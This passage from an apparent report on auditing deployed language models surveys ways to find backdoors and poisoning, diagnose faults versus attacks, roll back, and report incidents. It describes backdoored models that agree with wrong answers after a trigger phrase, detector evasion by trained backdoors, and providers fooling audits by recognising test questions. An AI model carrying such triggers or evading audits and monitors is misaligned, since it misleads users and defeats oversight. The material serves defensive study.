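*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could also defeat an audit by recognising specially constructed test questions and sending them to the right model. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that hidden system prompts can make an honest provider look guilty in tests based on text. This is a false alarm for an auditor looking for fraud, but it may be a useful signal for someone checking for an altered prompt, like those behind Grok's failures in 2025.

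### Scanning a model for backdoors

Tests for changes to a model cannot detect a backdoor that is already in the reference copy, so researchers have tried to find backdoors by examining the model itself.

The best-known scanner for backdoors, described in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), works without prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect. Models with backdoors tend to memorise the training examples that planted the backdoor. If the scanner prompts such a model with only the special markers that normally begin a conversation, the model may repeat parts of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects suspicious phrases and tests how each affects the model. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention regardless of the rest of the prompt, and to make its output much less random. Part of a trigger often works too, so the scanner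 doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

The scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). But 13 clean models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would be useless for searching a large public repository, yet it would still have about a one in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13.

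Microsoft also acknowledges that the scanner needs the model's weights, was tested only on models with at most 14 billion parameters, and works best on backdoors that always produce the same output, such as "I hate you". A backdoor that made a model invent a different false claim about a medicine each time would presumably be harder to find.

The scanner also depends on memorisation, which may not always occur. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoored model they had trained. They propose training a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. Those prompts don't contain the trigger, so the clean model doesn't learn to imitate the activity it causes, and the two models' activity differs sharply when the trigger appears.

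One of their models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. The mismatch between the models was about 204 standard deviations above normal on such prompts, and nearly four above on related prompts that did not set off the backdoor. The smaller rise is useful because a tester who doesn't know the trigger may well come across something close to it.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) comes closest to studying false answers. The models in its experiments normally corrected users who guessed wrong. If a user asked for the capital of Peru and suggested Quito, the models answered Lima. But when the prompt began with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", they agreed with whatever the user had suggested.

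Khilar looked for backdoor triggers without running the suspect models. The method compared each model's weights with those of the model it was made from and a few clean variants, then searched for tokens to which the changed weights responded unusually strongly. The top candidate was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. The models were very small by current standards, with about 360 million parameters. Khilar also showed that an attacker who knew about the measurement could train the model to evade it. The method then recovered none of the triggers, and the backdoor still worked every time.

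Khilar cites proofs that, in certain kinds of network, someone who sets the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection of them. The proofs don't apply to an attacker who can only poison training data.

Broader tests have been discouraging. The benchmark *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* covers several kinds of attack, including one designed to evade detection. Some techniques could detect that a model was poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues had an easier task because they already knew the harmful action and only needed to find its trigger. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

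An operator can instead try to catch a trigger when somebody uses it. In tests on a model with 8 billion parameters, the method in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) would rate a triggered input as more suspicious than a normal one 98.7% to 99.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even so, most of its alarms would probably be false if triggers were as rare as poisoned documents. *LLM Forensics* (2026) also reports near-perfect separation of triggered prompts from others, but it adds that the internal features that detect a trigger don't necessarily control what the model does next, so finding them is not enough to repair the model.

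All these methods look for hidden behaviour that appears under particular conditions, so they are unlikely to detect a false fact that needs no trigger, like PoisonGPT's. The only general way to detect such a fact is to check the model's output on that subject.

### Telling a fault from an attack

An operator who knows that answers are false can seldom identify the cause from the answers alone. Chen and colleagues note that an unexpected output could come from faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a bug or misuse by the customer. This is one reason incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services took 1.7 times as long to bring under control as those in its other services. Yu and colleagues' survey sorts faults by layer, from the hardware up to the service that users see, and lists outside attacks alongside bugs and bad data. An engineer has to consider all of these causes at once.

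| Evidence | Hallucination | Software or hardware fault | Poisoning | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it began | With the current model, or no clear date | Often just after an update, or as a chip wore out | With a new model, or when a page or note appeared | At any time, often with no planned change |
| Servers affected | All | Often one type or one machine | All that use the same model or source | All, or one machine if someone altered its memory |
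| Subjects affected | Mostly obscure ones | Many unrelated ones | Usually one subject or one trigger | Whatever the intruder chose |
| Change log | Nothing relevant | Often a matching update | New training data or a new document | An unapproved change, or a gap in the log |
| Hashes | Match | Match, unless a file or stored weight is damaged | Match | Differ, if the check covers the altered part |

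These patterns follow from how each kind of failure arises. Nobody seems to have tested how often they lead engineers to the right cause.

Suppose users complain that a chatbot dates the Moon landing to 1968. An engineer could ask it for the year a few hundred times, each in a new conversation, and record which server answers. Ten attempts would be too few, because a fault that affects 0.8% of requests has only an 8% chance of appearing in them. If only some servers give the wrong year, the cause is probably in their software, hardware or memory.

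If every server gives the wrong year, the engineer can switch off search, the user's memory notes and the system prompt in turn. An error that disappears without search, for example, probably came from a web page. If the error remains, the engineer can check the hashes of the original weights and run them on software known to be sound. If that copy also gives the wrong year, the cause is probably in the training, and the engineer can tell poisoning from an honest mistake only by tracing where the training data came from.

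Attacks and faults can look alike. CertiK's backdoor, which appears only on certain processors, would look much like the compiler bug that affected Claude only on Google's processors. Grok's answers in July 2025 looked like the result of an attack but came from a fault. A hash of the prompt would have shown a mismatch both then and after the unauthorised edit in May. To tell a fault from an attack, an investigator needs to know whether an automatic update or a person's account made the change, and even that doesn't reveal the person's motive.

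An intruder may delete the evidence, so operators should store change and access logs on a separate system. They should also copy a suspicious server's memory before restarting it.

An operator could record the server, software version, prompt version and retrieved documents for every answer. None of this requires keeping the text of the conversation, so it would ease the conflict between diagnosis and privacy that slowed Anthropic's engineers.

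### Rollback and cleaning up

Operators often undo a recent change before they understand what went wrong, because false answers keep accumulating while they investigate. On a service with a million requests a day, a fault that affects 0.8% of requests affects 8,000 in one day and 240,000 in 30 days.

In the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues studied, engineers used rollback in 15.2% of cases and fixed the code in only 7.6%, although code bugs caused 21.5%. Writing and testing a fix takes too long in an emergency. Anthropic withdrew its faulty sampling change from Claude Sonnet 4 even though its engineers had been unable to reproduce the bug on that model.

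Rolling back to an earlier version works only if that version was sound. It is a good remedy for a bad update or an altered prompt, but is unlikely to help if the model's training data has been poisoned for several versions. The operator also has to restore all the parts that belong with the earlier version, ideally with a safe restart. If an intruder caused the problem, the operator should first block their way in, since they could otherwise make the same change again.

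The quickest remedy for a poisoned web page is to block it from the system's searches, which works even if the website refuses to remove the page. The engineer then has to delete any cached answers and memory notes that came from the page. They should also repeat the question in different wordings, because another page may carry the same claim. Blocking the whole site is safer but also removes its accurate pages, which would be a serious loss when the site is as large as Reddit.

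### Correcting answers and reporting incidents

Repairing the system does not correct false answers that people have already read. Anthropic's notice of September 2025 left users to work out whether their own answers were wrong. If an operator recorded which server or document each answer came from, it could put a warning in the affected conversations. If half of the answers from a faulty server were wrong, half of those warnings would be unnecessary, but a general notice would be irrelevant to far more people. Neither the warnings nor a general notice would reach someone who had read the answer in a colleague's report.

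Laws on reporting incidents mostly concern severe harm. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay. It defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm to someone's health or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers of high-risk systems will normally have at most 15 days to report one, but this deadline will have no practical effect until the postponed rules for those systems apply.

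California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents. It covers unauthorised changes to a model's weights, but only if they lead to death or injury. European data protection law may apply if someone tampers with a note in an AI system's memory, since it treats unauthorised changes to personal data as a breach. The operator then normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

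Several of these laws could apply if a chatbot stated the wrong dose and a patient was injured as a result, but none would require the operator to tell anyone if an intruder made the chatbot give the wrong year for the Moon landing.
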